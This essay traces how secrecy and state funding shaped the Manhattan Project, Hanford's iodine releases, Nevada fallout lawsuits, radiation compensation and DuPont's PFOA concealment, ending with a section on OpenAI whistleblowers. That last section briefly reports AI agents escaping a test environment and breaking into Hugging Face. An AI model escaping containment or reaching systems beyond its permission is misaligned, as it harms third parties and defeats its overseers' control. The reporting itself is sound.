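At first officials paid for the bomb out of money that Congress had granted for other purposes, such as the general funds of the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they needed too much money to continue this way. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, Bush, and George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, met the leaders of the House of Representatives: Speaker Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. In June Stimson and Bush met four senators, Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. The officials asked the legislators to hide the money and discourage debate about it.

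Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". The reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, searched the floor debate records and found that nobody had asked about it.

Accounts differ on how much the leaders understood. The Congressional Research Service, relying on Groves and others, reports that they gave the War Department a "blank check" while knowing nothing about the project. But Thomas wrote in his memoirs that he was astonished to hear of a bomb that a single plane could drop, with tens of thousands of times the power of TNT. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who managed the project under Groves, recalled in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview (Part 3)* that Stimson had concealed nothing from key members. The leaders probably knew what they were buying but could not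 judge whether it would work or what it should cost.

Two other legislators came close to finding out. Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and it began asking about the project's plants. Stimson telephoned him in June 1943 to say that the matter was secret, and Truman agreed at once to leave it alone. (A record of this call survives, though Nichols remembered that it was Roosevelt who stopped Truman.) Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who paid for his own trips to look for waste at military sites, grew suspicious when the Army would not let him into Oak Ridge. He and a few colleagues got a tour in the spring of 1945, when the project's leaders wanted another $600 million or $800 million.

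The project kept one form of financial discipline. Nichols said it never had enough money to finish the bomb, but always had enough to meet its commitments and pay for closing down. This was a little like the staged funding rounds of venture capital, except that few of the people who voted for the money knew there were any results to examine.

### DuPont's one-dollar fee

The government wanted DuPont to design, build and run Hanford. DuPont's staff spent three days reviewing the science in November 1942 and found serious difficulties but no fatal obstacle. The company suggested comparing plutonium with the other routes before going ahead. It repeated its reluctance when the government approached it again in December, but signed a preliminary contract on 21 December.

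*1943 Memorandum Construction* (1943), which the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago drew up before the final contract, explains why DuPont hesitated. If the cooling water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, the water in the reactor's central tubes would begin to boil within three seconds. The uranium might burn and release a cloud of radioactive smoke, which would kill or injure people until the air diluted it. The planners chose a site with no town of more than 1,000 people within twenty miles of a reactor. They warned that no precautions would guarantee safety, and that extreme secrecy was making the work slower and worse. The memorandum ranks speed, assurance of production and safety above cost.

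DuPont received its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government agreed to indemnify it for injuries and damage. Even an ordinary fee of, say, 5 per cent on a $350 million plant would have been only $17.5 million, and a single accident could have cost far more. Without the indemnity, directors with a duty to shareholders could hardly have accepted that risk when nobody could estimate the odds.

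The tiny fee had more to do with reputation. With an indemnity, DuPont could have taken a normal profit at little risk. But critics had accused it of profiteering from the First World War, and it feared being called a "merchant of death" again. It also promised to leave the bomb business after the war and offered its patents to the government. The government took so long to close the contract that DuPont received its dollar only years later. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported the delay when the company accepted the same fee for a hydrogen bomb plant.

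Shavell's model shows that a firm has less reason to be careful if it will not pay for accidents. But DuPont also could not profit from cutting corners, and its engineers were cautious by habit. The plan called for about 1,500 uranium tubes in each reactor, and the engineers left room for about 500 more. Soon after the first reactor started in 1944, it shut down because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing too many neutrons. Loading the extra tubes solved the problem.

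### Igniting the atmosphere

At a 1942 meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb could set fire to the air. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other or with hydrogen from water vapour. If that fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led the plutonium research. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells their meeting from Compton's later account.

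Whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere depends on whether hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss is radiation from very hot electrons, and most of that radiation passes through the surrounding air without heating it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed they did so about as often as their size allowed. Even on that assumption, the losses exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs much larger than the planned ones could heat enough air to those temperatures.

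Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, soon concluded, correctly, that the danger was not real. But the people who checked the calculation were also building the bomb, and no independent body reviewed their work. In 1946, a year after Trinity, physicists at Los Alamos still wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Private funding would not have made anyone check more carefully, because under limited liability owners can lose only what they invested, which is trivial next to the loss of everyone on Earth.

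### Fallout from Trinity

Fallout was a much more likely danger, and it threatened the people who lived nearby. A few months before Trinity, the Los Alamos physicists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee calculated that radioactive dust could be hazardous well beyond the test site. The project's doctors pressed Groves to prepare for this. He agreed to send out radiation monitors and to keep soldiers and trucks ready for an evacuation, but nobody warned the ranchers and townspeople, because a warning would have revealed the secret.

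Groves also had a deadline, because Truman was about to meet Churchill and Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked. Thunderstorms delayed the Trinity test by about an hour and a half. Monitors later found high radiation around twenty miles to the north-east, near occupied ranches, but the Army evacuated no one. It told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Within a week Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, advised Groves to hold any similar test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. Until 2025, Congress's compensation scheme for people exposed to nuclear tests did not cover those who had lived near Trinity.

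Groves therefore knew of the hazard and took some precautions, but he alone weighed it against the schedule. At Los Alamos, Reines later reviewed the evidence in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb* to help decide whether further tests were feasible without too much harm to American lives and property. At Hanford, DuPont's demand for an indemnity had helped to get the dangers written down before the plant was finished, but the people living around Trinity had no contract through which to make such a demand.

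### After the German threat had gone

Fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for the hurry, but by late 1944 the project's leaders were fairly sure there was none. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left that December because he no longer saw a justification for the work. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He later said that many of them stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, or because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan.

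The official purpose had changed by 23 April 1945, two weeks before Germany surrendered. In a memo of that date, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) justified the bomb as a way to end the war sooner and keep the United States ahead in atomic weapons. Some scientists in Chicago argued against using it on a city without warning. Their report reached a government committee, but Oppenheimer and other senior scientists opposed it. The Army also blocked Leo Szilard, who had helped start the effort, when he tried to raise such questions.

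The money already spent probably made the project harder to stop. Most of the cost was in plants that already existed, so stopping in 1945 would have saved relatively little, as in Dewatripont and Maskin's model of a funder who finishes what he has started. Stopping was also politically risky. James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that failure would bring relentless investigation of the nearly $2 billion spent, and keeping Congress ignorant had made stopping more embarrassing. Still, the war with Japan was reason enough to continue for most of those involved, and I doubt the project would have stopped even if it had been cheap.

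### State money without the war

Germany is the best evidence that state funding alone did not produce the Manhattan Project's speed. Its army reviewed the prospects in early 1942 and judged a bomb feasible, but expected the war to end before one was ready, so it paid only for a small reactor program. Roosevelt approved the American project largely on Bush's advice, apparently without outside consultation. Wellerstein thinks the United States might well have delayed or avoided the project too if more people had taken part in the decision.

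The war also explains much of the secrecy. Nichols doubted that the government could have hidden hundreds of millions of dollars in peacetime, and added that it should not be allowed to. DuPont's indemnity was also partly a product of wartime practice. Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2003) describes an extremely broad indemnity in the company's 1940 contract for an ordinary munitions plant, and such terms were apparently not unusual then.

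The Apollo program suggests that a state can also move quickly without a war. Congress funded it openly, at the same peak share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, and it put people on the Moon eight years after the decision to go there. Rivalry with the Soviet Union made it urgent. In both programs the state paid for something that no customer would have bought, and it could keep paying when costs rose. However much they feared Germany, investors in 1942 would have had no way to earn a return on three separation plants and a set of untested reactors.

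## American nuclear weapons production and the people it exposed

Hanford kept making plutonium after the war, and in 1951 the government began exploding atomic bombs above ground in Nevada. Wind carried radioactive material from both places over farms and towns. People who blamed it for their cancers could rarely win damages from the government, and the few who won verdicts against its contractors received modest sums. Congress later compensated some of the people who became ill.

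An agency that nobody can sue has as little to lose in court as the poorest firm in Shavell's model. The weapons program therefore lets us check whether immunity makes officials reckless or whether they took risks for other reasons.

### Iodine from Hanford

Workers at Hanford dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, releasing radioactive iodine-131 into the air. It settled on pasture, and cows that ate the grass passed it into their milk. The thyroid gland collects iodine, so children who drank fresh milk were at particular risk.

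In Hanford's early years, plutonium was so urgent that workers processed the fuel after only a few days of cooling, according to the National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR*. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, so fuel left to cool for 80 days contains roughly a thousandth of its original iodine-131. Longer cooling would have required storage space and time, but no new equipment. In 1986 the Department of Energy ordered HEDR, a project to reconstruct the releases and the doses people received. *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases*, from the federal health agency ATSDR, reports HEDR's estimate that the separation plants released 740,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine, most of it between 1944 and 1951. The highest doses came before 1950, when nobody had yet developed equipment to limit iodine releases, according to *Reconstruction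 of radionuclide releases from the Hanford Site, 1944-1972*.

One release, in December 1949, was deliberate. Hanford's staff dissolved a batch of fuel for a classified military experiment called the Green Run, which put somewhere between 8,000 and 14,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air. The public learned of Hanford's releases only after the government opened old records in 1986. The Green Run is the most notorious release, but it made up no more than 2 per cent of the total, and nearly all the rest came from ordinary production.

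It is much less clear how many people the iodine made ill. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study examined 3,440 people who had grown up in the area and compared people with high and low estimated doses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2002) reported that the risk of thyroid disease was about the same whatever the dose. According to the CDC's *HTDS Guide*, this does not prove that the iodine had no effect, but any added risk is probably too small for the best available methods to detect.

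Critics wrote to the CDC that the researchers had exaggerated the study's statistical power and had not dealt properly with uncertain doses or with fallout from Nevada. *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study*, on the website of the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a campaign group, describes the letter. The point about doses is serious, because if researchers mistakenly put some heavily exposed people in the low-dose group, the two groups will look more alike than they really are. The study could easily have missed a small effect for this reason, though it would probably have detected a large one.

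### Fallout from Nevada

The government carried out 100 atmospheric tests in Nevada between January 1951 and July 1962. The president approved each series of tests. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine-131 from 90 of the tests had given the country's 160 million people an average thyroid dose of about 2 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. In the 1950s a routine thyroid scan gave a child 200 to 300 rads, but few children had one, while almost everyone was exposed to some fallout.

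The institute's central estimate is 49,000 thyroid cancers from the fallout, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000 (Los Angeles Times, 2003). The range is wide because researchers had to estimate how much fallout landed in each place, how much milk people drank, and how much cancer a small dose causes. A National Academies committee that reviewed the work thought the national total was sound but the county figures were too uncertain to determine any individual's dose. Except near the test site, officials had measured fallout directly at only about 100 places nationwide.

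Even if the central figure is right, it amounts to about one person in 3,300, and no medical test can show which cancers the fallout caused. This is a problem in court, where a claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the illness. Suppose 1,000 people in a region would have developed thyroid cancer anyway and fallout adds another 200 cases. The chance that fallout caused any one patient's cancer is then one in six. If all 1,200 patients sued with no better evidence, they would all lose, even though the government had harmed 200 of them.

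### Suing the government

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gave people a general right to sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, much as they could sue a private employer. A judge hears these cases without a jury. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that members of the armed forces cannot use the Act for injuries that arise from their service. This ruled out claims by soldiers who had taken part in nuclear weapons tests.

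Civilians who sued the government faced the discretionary function exception, which keeps the government immune when an official exercises judgment over policy, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". The Supreme Court read the exception broadly in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), after two shiploads of government fertiliser exploded at Texas City. It applied the exception to the cabinet's decision to export the fertiliser, and also to the temperature at which workers bagged it and the failure to warn people nearby.

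The law became less certain in 1955, when the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a lighthouse that the government had failed to keep working. Lower courts began to treat carelessness in carrying out a policy differently from the policy itself. In *Bulloch v. United States* (1956), the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah heard a claim by ranchers whose sheep had died after a nuclear test. The judge wrote that the government could be liable for failing to warn herders of fallout it expected, but the ranchers lost because he was not persuaded that fallout had killed the sheep.

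In August 1979 people from Utah, Arizona and Nevada brought a much larger case, which eventually had 1,192 plaintiffs. A federal task force had recommended that the government accept responsibility for a small number of deaths and illnesses, but the White House disbanded it, according to the journalist Susan Stranaham. The 13-week trial in 1982 covered 24 claims that lawyers for both sides had chosen as typical. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah ruled for the plaintiffs in nine claims and for the government in 14, and left one undecided.

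Jenkins mainly criticized the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the tests, for failing to measure people's exposure properly or tell them enough about it. For example, it had given radiation badges to only some residents and had chosen not to test milk samples "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

The government appealed and won on all nine claims in the Tenth Circuit's *Allen v. United States* (1987). By then the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about aircraft inspections, that the exception depends on the kind of decision an official makes, not the official's rank. The appeal judges noted that the commission had written a safety plan for each test and that nobody had shown its staff disobeying one. The plaintiffs argued that the plans should have been better, which the court called "probably correct" but not enough to make the government liable.

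The ruling gives an agency some reason to keep its safety rules vague. The plaintiffs might have had a case if the commission had ordered its staff to test milk and the staff had forgotten, but they had none because it never gave the order. Monroe McKay, one of the three judges, agreed with the result but complained that the rule "the king can do no wrong" had survived in all but trivial matters. He said that only Congress could help the victims.

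Uranium miners whom the Public Health Service had not warned about radiation lost their case in the same way. Suing the companies that had worked on the tests did not help either, because Congress had made the government the defendant in place of the companies, and courts then dismissed those claims under the exception and the *Feres* rule.

### Suing the contractors at Hanford

That substitution did not protect the companies at Hanford. In 1991 residents of the surrounding area sued DuPont, General Electric and three later contractors. Exchange Monitor reports that the number of claimants peaked at about 3,550 according to their lawyers, or 5,000 according to the defence. The government had indemnified the contractors.

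The contractors claimed the government contractor defence, which can shield a company that made what the government told it to make. Addicott (1997), in *Double Indemnity for Operators of Nuclear Facilities?*, objected that companies already protected against paying damages did not need protection from being sued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court also rejected the defence in *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008) and upheld strict liability, so the plaintiffs had only to show that the iodine had made them ill.

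Juries heard only six of the plaintiffs' claims, all in 2005. They rejected four and awarded the other two plaintiffs a total of about $545,000, which Fox News (2015) describes as far less than the cost of bringing the case to trial. The appeal court later overturned three of the four verdicts for the defence because of mistakes over evidence. By the time the judge closed the case in 2015, 24 years after it began, the remaining plaintiffs had dropped their claims or settled. The settlements were confidential, so the total paid is not publicly known.

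A Hanford resident interviewed for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Hanford Downwinders' Struggle for Justice* said the government spent $80 million on the contractors' defence. This isn't an official figure, but if it is right, the defence cost nearly 150 times as much as the two awards, enough to give 3,000 plaintiffs about $27,000 each.

The Hanford litigation gives some idea of what would have happened in *Allen* if the government had lost its immunity. The Hanford plaintiffs could sue without having to prove negligence, and the treasury would cover any damages the defendants owed. Most plaintiffs still got no verdict in their favour, because a court could not tell whose illness the iodine had caused.

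### What Congress paid

The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 avoided this difficulty by not requiring proof of cause or fault. Claimants had to show that they had been in a listed area or done certain work during certain years, and that they had later developed a listed disease. The act originally paid $50,000 to "downwinders" (people who had lived downwind of the Nevada site), $75,000 to people who had taken part in tests and $100,000 to uranium workers.

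Congress let the scheme close to new claims in June 2024 and revived it in July 2025. The new law pays downwinders and test participants $100,000. It extends to all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, adding people who lived near the Trinity test. It also covers uranium workers employed as late as 1990, instead of 1971. People with certain cancers who lived near nuclear waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska can claim at least $50,000, and their survivors can claim $25,000. Claims must arrive by the end of 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026).

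The table uses the Justice Department's *Awards to Date 08/28/2026* (2026).

| | Claims from before July 2025 | Claims under the 2025 law, to 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Downwinders approved | 27,316 ($1,367 million) | 3,992 ($399 million) |
| Test participants approved | 5,768 ($422 million) | 70 ($7 million) |
| Uranium workers approved | 9,515 ($951 million) | 323 ($32 million) |
| Waste claimants approved | not covered | 5,365 ($243 million) |
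| Denied | 14,480 | 46 |
| Still waiting | 2 | 41,913 |

The old scheme turned down about a quarter of the claims it decided. The new one has turned down almost none, but that may be because officials dealt with the clearest claims first. By 17 November 2026, people had filed more than 67,000 claims under the new law, and the Justice Department (2026) had approved over 14,000 of them, worth more than $1 billion. Payments since 1990 therefore exceed $3.7 billion.

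Weapons workers have been better compensated than the plants' neighbours. Congress created a separate program for the workers in 2000, and it has paid more than $27 billion in compensation and medical benefits, according to PolicyRisk's *EEOICPA* (2026). The compensation act still does not cover people who drank contaminated milk near Hanford, in Washington State.

### Whether liability would have changed the risks

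Officials' failure to take cheap precautions is the best evidence that immunity made them careless. Iodine-131 decays so fast that families could have avoided much of the dose by giving their children powdered or stored milk for some weeks after a test. An agency that expected to pay compensation for the resulting cancers would have had a financial reason to tell families this.

The timing does not fit this explanation very well. The government's immunity was in doubt in 1955 and 1956, when judges accepted that it might be liable for careless operations, yet atmospheric testing in Nevada continued until 1958 and resumed briefly in 1962. The heavy releases at Hanford began during the war, when DuPont already had its indemnity.

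National security would probably have outweighed the cost of damages anyway. At the compensation act's current rate of $100,000 a person, 49,000 thyroid cancers would cost $4.9 billion, and 212,000 would cost about $21 billion. Courts might have awarded more, and thyroid cancer was not the only possible harm, but it is hard to imagine a president in the 1950s giving up nuclear tests to save sums of this size. The judges in the *Allen* appeal noted that officials had explicitly weighed public safety against what they saw as a national necessity.

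National security is a much better reason for holding the tests than for leaving milk unchecked, since officials could have done both the tests and the checks. They seem to have held back because they feared that warnings would turn the public against the program. The prospect of paying damages might have overcome that fear, or it might have made them even more secretive. Immunity probably had little effect on whether the tests took place and somewhat more on how carefully the commission protected people nearby.

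Legislatures do pay, but too late to influence the people who took the risks. Downwinders from the first Nevada tests waited 39 years for the compensation act, and people near Trinity waited 80. The money came from general revenue, long after Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The act has still compensated people better than the courts have. It has paid more than 50,000 claims, while *Allen* led to no lasting awards and the Hanford jury trials led to two.

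### The cost of cleaning up Hanford

The largest cost is cleaning up the Hanford site. In April 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that finishing the cleanup would cost between $364 billion and $589.4 billion, on top of the $65 billion already spent. Active work would last until 2086, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*. Cary's *Up to $590 billion still needed to clean up Hanford Site* reports that the upper estimate had been $640 billion three years earlier.

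These numbers could still change a lot. The GAO, Congress's audit office, warned in March 2026 that officials at several nuclear sites had not yet chosen their final cleanup methods. It also suggested that Hanford could save $18 billion by filling closed waste tanks with grout, a kind of cement.

A private owner facing such a bill would have gone bankrupt long ago and left the waste to the state. The government can keep paying, which is an advantage of a soft budget constraint, but Congress decides the amount each year. Tri-Cities Business News reports that, according to Washington State officials, meeting the agreed deadlines would take $6.15 billion in the 2026 fiscal year. Even if Congress granted that much every year, covering the low estimate would take 59 years.

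## Classification and trade secrecy at one company: DuPont

DuPont kept its neighbours ignorant of pollution at two plants, one under government secrecy and the other under its own. It ran Hanford for the government from 1943 until General Electric took over in September 1946, and the Army classified nearly everything about the place. From 1951 it used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works near Parkersburg, West Virginia. People were exposed to Hanford's iodine mainly through milk and to PFOA through tap water, and in both cases they didn't find out for decades.

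### What makes nuclear information secret

Most American state secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated nuclear information differently by creating a category called Restricted Data, which now covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that such information is "born classified", even if a private citizen produces it without government help. The Act continued the Manhattan Project's strict controls, which had extended military secrecy to many employees of private companies for the first time. DuPont worked almost entirely under the Army's rules, because the Act became law only a month before the company left Hanford.

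Under the current regulations (*Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed secret until an Energy Department official rules on it. Some other secrets are declassified automatically after a set time, but Restricted Data never is.

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request federal records. One of its exemptions covers information that another statute requires an agency to withhold. In 2013 the National Archives applied that exemption to a request about the chemist W. F. Libby's uranium enrichment patent. After the Department of Energy reviewed the documents, the Archives released one in full and seven with parts withheld.

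The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and ten years for disclosing it with only reason to believe it would have that effect. A worker who told a neighbour about iodine in the milk would probably have fitted neither description. For other unauthorised disclosures by employees or contractors, the Act provides only a fine, now up to $12,500. Losing a security clearance, and the job with it, was probably a more realistic threat than prison or a fine.

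### What makes company information secret

No official has to approve a trade secret, but its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can then sue people who disclose it, and stealing a trade secret for commercial gain is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. In practice, secrecy depends mostly on confidentiality agreements and the fear of dismissal.

Trade secrecy does not excuse a company from reporting dangers. Since 1976 the Toxic Substances Control Act has required chemical manufacturers to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately about information suggesting a substantial risk to health. But the company first judges which information meets that standard, and the EPA can't easily tell that a study is missing if it doesn't know the study exists.

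The public has even less information, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private companies and exempts trade secrets that they give to the government. When DuPont belatedly handed over three studies in which rats had inhaled fluorine-based chemicals, it claimed the chemicals' names as confidential business information, so the EPA knew the names but the public did not.

### Hanford's records

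By January 1946, while DuPont still ran Hanford, the site's radiation safety chief, Herbert Parker, was calculating how much radioactive iodine edible plants could safely carry. The military had a legitimate reason to keep iodine figures secret, because the amount in the air could help reveal how much plutonium Hanford was making. The Air Force ordered the Green Run of 1949 to practise estimating Soviet production in the same way. But this hardly explains why many of Hanford's monitoring records from the 1940s were still secret in the 1980s.

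Officials also used classification to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. In an April 1947 letter, the Atomic Energy Commission told a researcher to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The letter concerned experiments such as the wartime injection of plutonium into hospital patients. Deseret News' *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994) reported that the commission had an insurance division to screen data that might lead to claims. The *ACHRE Report*, by the federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, found that the government had also hidden releases into the environment, for mixed reasons. Congress had opened the government to negligence suits only in 1946, so the letter is some evidence that the prospect of liability can make an agency more secretive instead of more careful.

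The records became public after the government restarted a plutonium plant at Hanford in 1983. The reporter Karen Dorn Steele describes what followed in The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*. In 1984 a worker called her to warn of a possible explosion, and said the call put her own security clearance at risk. Farmers across the river told Dorn Steele about cancers, and about hundreds of lambs born dead and mummified in the early 1960s. Newspapers and activists then requested Hanford's records under the Freedom of Information Act.

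After a long internal debate, the Energy Department released 19,000 pages in February 1986, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, or in March, according to Dorn Steele. People reading them came across the Green Run. Congress's auditors later found twelve more secret releases of radiation, and further government searches raised the number to several hundred, at sites around the country. The newspaper still had to go to court for some of the most sensitive Hanford documents.

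### DuPont's PFOA files

DuPont's toxicologists knew by 1961 that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats, and DuPont tested its pregnant workers and their babies. Two of seven babies had eye defects, too few cases to prove anything, but blood tests showed that PFOA passed from mother to fetus. In 1984 the company found the chemical in local tap water. By 1987 DuPont knew the level in nearby homes exceeded its own guideline of 1 part per billion, according to a settlement memorandum posted by the EPA (2013).

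The EPA came close to finding out in 1997, when it asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA as part of a waste permit. DuPont replied within about a month but left out the 1981 blood tests.

A farmer succeeded where the regulator had failed. Wilbur Tennant's cattle were dying beside a creek that ran from a DuPont landfill, and in 1999 he sued. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, found a passing reference to PFOA and demanded everything the company had on it. DuPont refused until a judge ordered it to comply, and it then produced more than 110,000 pages. Bilott sent the most important ones to the EPA on 6 March 2001. (The EPA memorandum says that they came from a class action by local residents, but that suit began only in August 2001.)

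The EPA filed its complaint in July 2004. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, said in CSRwire's *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005) that the agency had learned of the cover-up from the group's petition. The petition may have pushed the EPA to act, but by then the agency had held Bilott's documents for three years.

The fine for withholding the 1981 tests alone could have reached $183.8 million, based on the legal maximum of $25,000 a day, later $27,500, for nearly twenty years. If a judge had counted only the last five years, the maximum would have been $16.6 million. If the judge had instead decided that the missing data had not directly disrupted the EPA's work, the agency's policy would have divided the full sum by 30, leaving $6.1 million. DuPont settled all eight charges in December 2005 for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for research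 and school science projects. According to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*, it did not admit liability.

The fine was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but it comes to only about $1,400 for each day DuPont withheld the 1981 tests. The agency judged that DuPont had gained much less than the fine by not reporting, but that calculation seems to leave out what the company earned by using PFOA undisturbed. Still, the EPA noticed a significant increase in reports from other companies after it filed the case.

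The residents' class action cost DuPont far more. In a 2004 settlement, the parties agreed to let three independent epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, decide which diseases had a "probable link" to PFOA, meaning that a connection was more likely than not. DuPont agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause those diseases in class members, but each person still had to show that it had caused their own illness. About 69,000 people gave blood samples or medical histories. In 2011 and 2012, the panel reported probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and pregnancy-induced high blood pressure.

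DuPont then lost several trials. In February 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims, an average of roughly $189,000 each. The Hanford plaintiffs had much less success in court. The PFOA claimants had better evidence that the pollution caused disease, and DuPont had agreed in advance to accept the panel's answer. DuPont also had no government indemnity to pay for decades of defence.

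### Two secrets compared

| | Iodine at Hanford | PFOA at Washington Works |
|---|---|---|
| Plant's staff knew | By January 1946 | Animal studies by 1961, placenta tests in 1981, tap water in 1984 |
| Outsiders learned | The public in 1986 | The EPA in 2001 |
| Delay | 40 years | 17 to 40 years |
| Who could compel disclosure | Congress, or a court in a freedom-of-information case | A court in a lawsuit, or the EPA if it knew what to ask for |
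| Threat to an insider who spoke | Loss of clearance, a fine, possibly prison | Dismissal, a lawsuit |
| How the secret got out | A worker's tip, then records requests | A farmer's lawsuit |
| Penalty for concealment | None | $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million in projects |

The delays are surprisingly similar, given that the threats were much harsher under classification than under trade secrecy. Both secrets came out only after someone outside had reason to be suspicious, partly because farm animals were dying. The dates also matter, because before 1966 nobody could have made a freedom-of-information request for Hanford's records, and before 1976 DuPont had no duty under the Toxic Substances Control Act to report its PFOA studies.

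The source of funding made more difference to how outsiders could get the files. They could get Hanford's through records requests because the government owned them. Records requests didn't cover DuPont's files, but a lawsuit could force the company to hand them over and could cost its shareholders money. The EPA could also fine DuPont, whereas no one fined the officials or contractors who had kept Hanford's releases secret.

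### Secrecy and whistleblowers at OpenAI

Frontier AI companies pay people partly in shares, which gives them a way to keep former staff quiet that a government laboratory lacks. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

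In June a group of mostly current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks publicly after other channels have failed. Broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half of the signatories withheld their names.

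California addressed part of this problem in 2025 with a law called SB 53. Large frontier AI developers must publish their safety plans. They can remove trade secrets, but must explain in general terms what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It protects them only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or power to investigate, and not if they tell a journalist or an outside auditor.

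The limits of that protection became relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and given outside auditors data on only one week of the operation.

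News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

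The researchers give a different account. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, says the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with it. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also deny telling The Information, a news site, about problems with monitoring a new model.

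Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule about information while doing useful safety work. Outsiders can't tell while OpenAI withholds its evidence. Even if the company was right about all three, the lack of an explanation gives the remaining staff a reason to avoid outside auditors. SB 53 would not obviously have helped Korbak, because METR is not among the recipients covered by the law's protections for disclosures.

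Legal protection may not be enough to get employees to come forward. Since 1976, the Toxic Substances Control Act had barred retaliation against employees who helped enforce it, yet the EPA got DuPont's documents from a farmer's lawyer rather than an employee.

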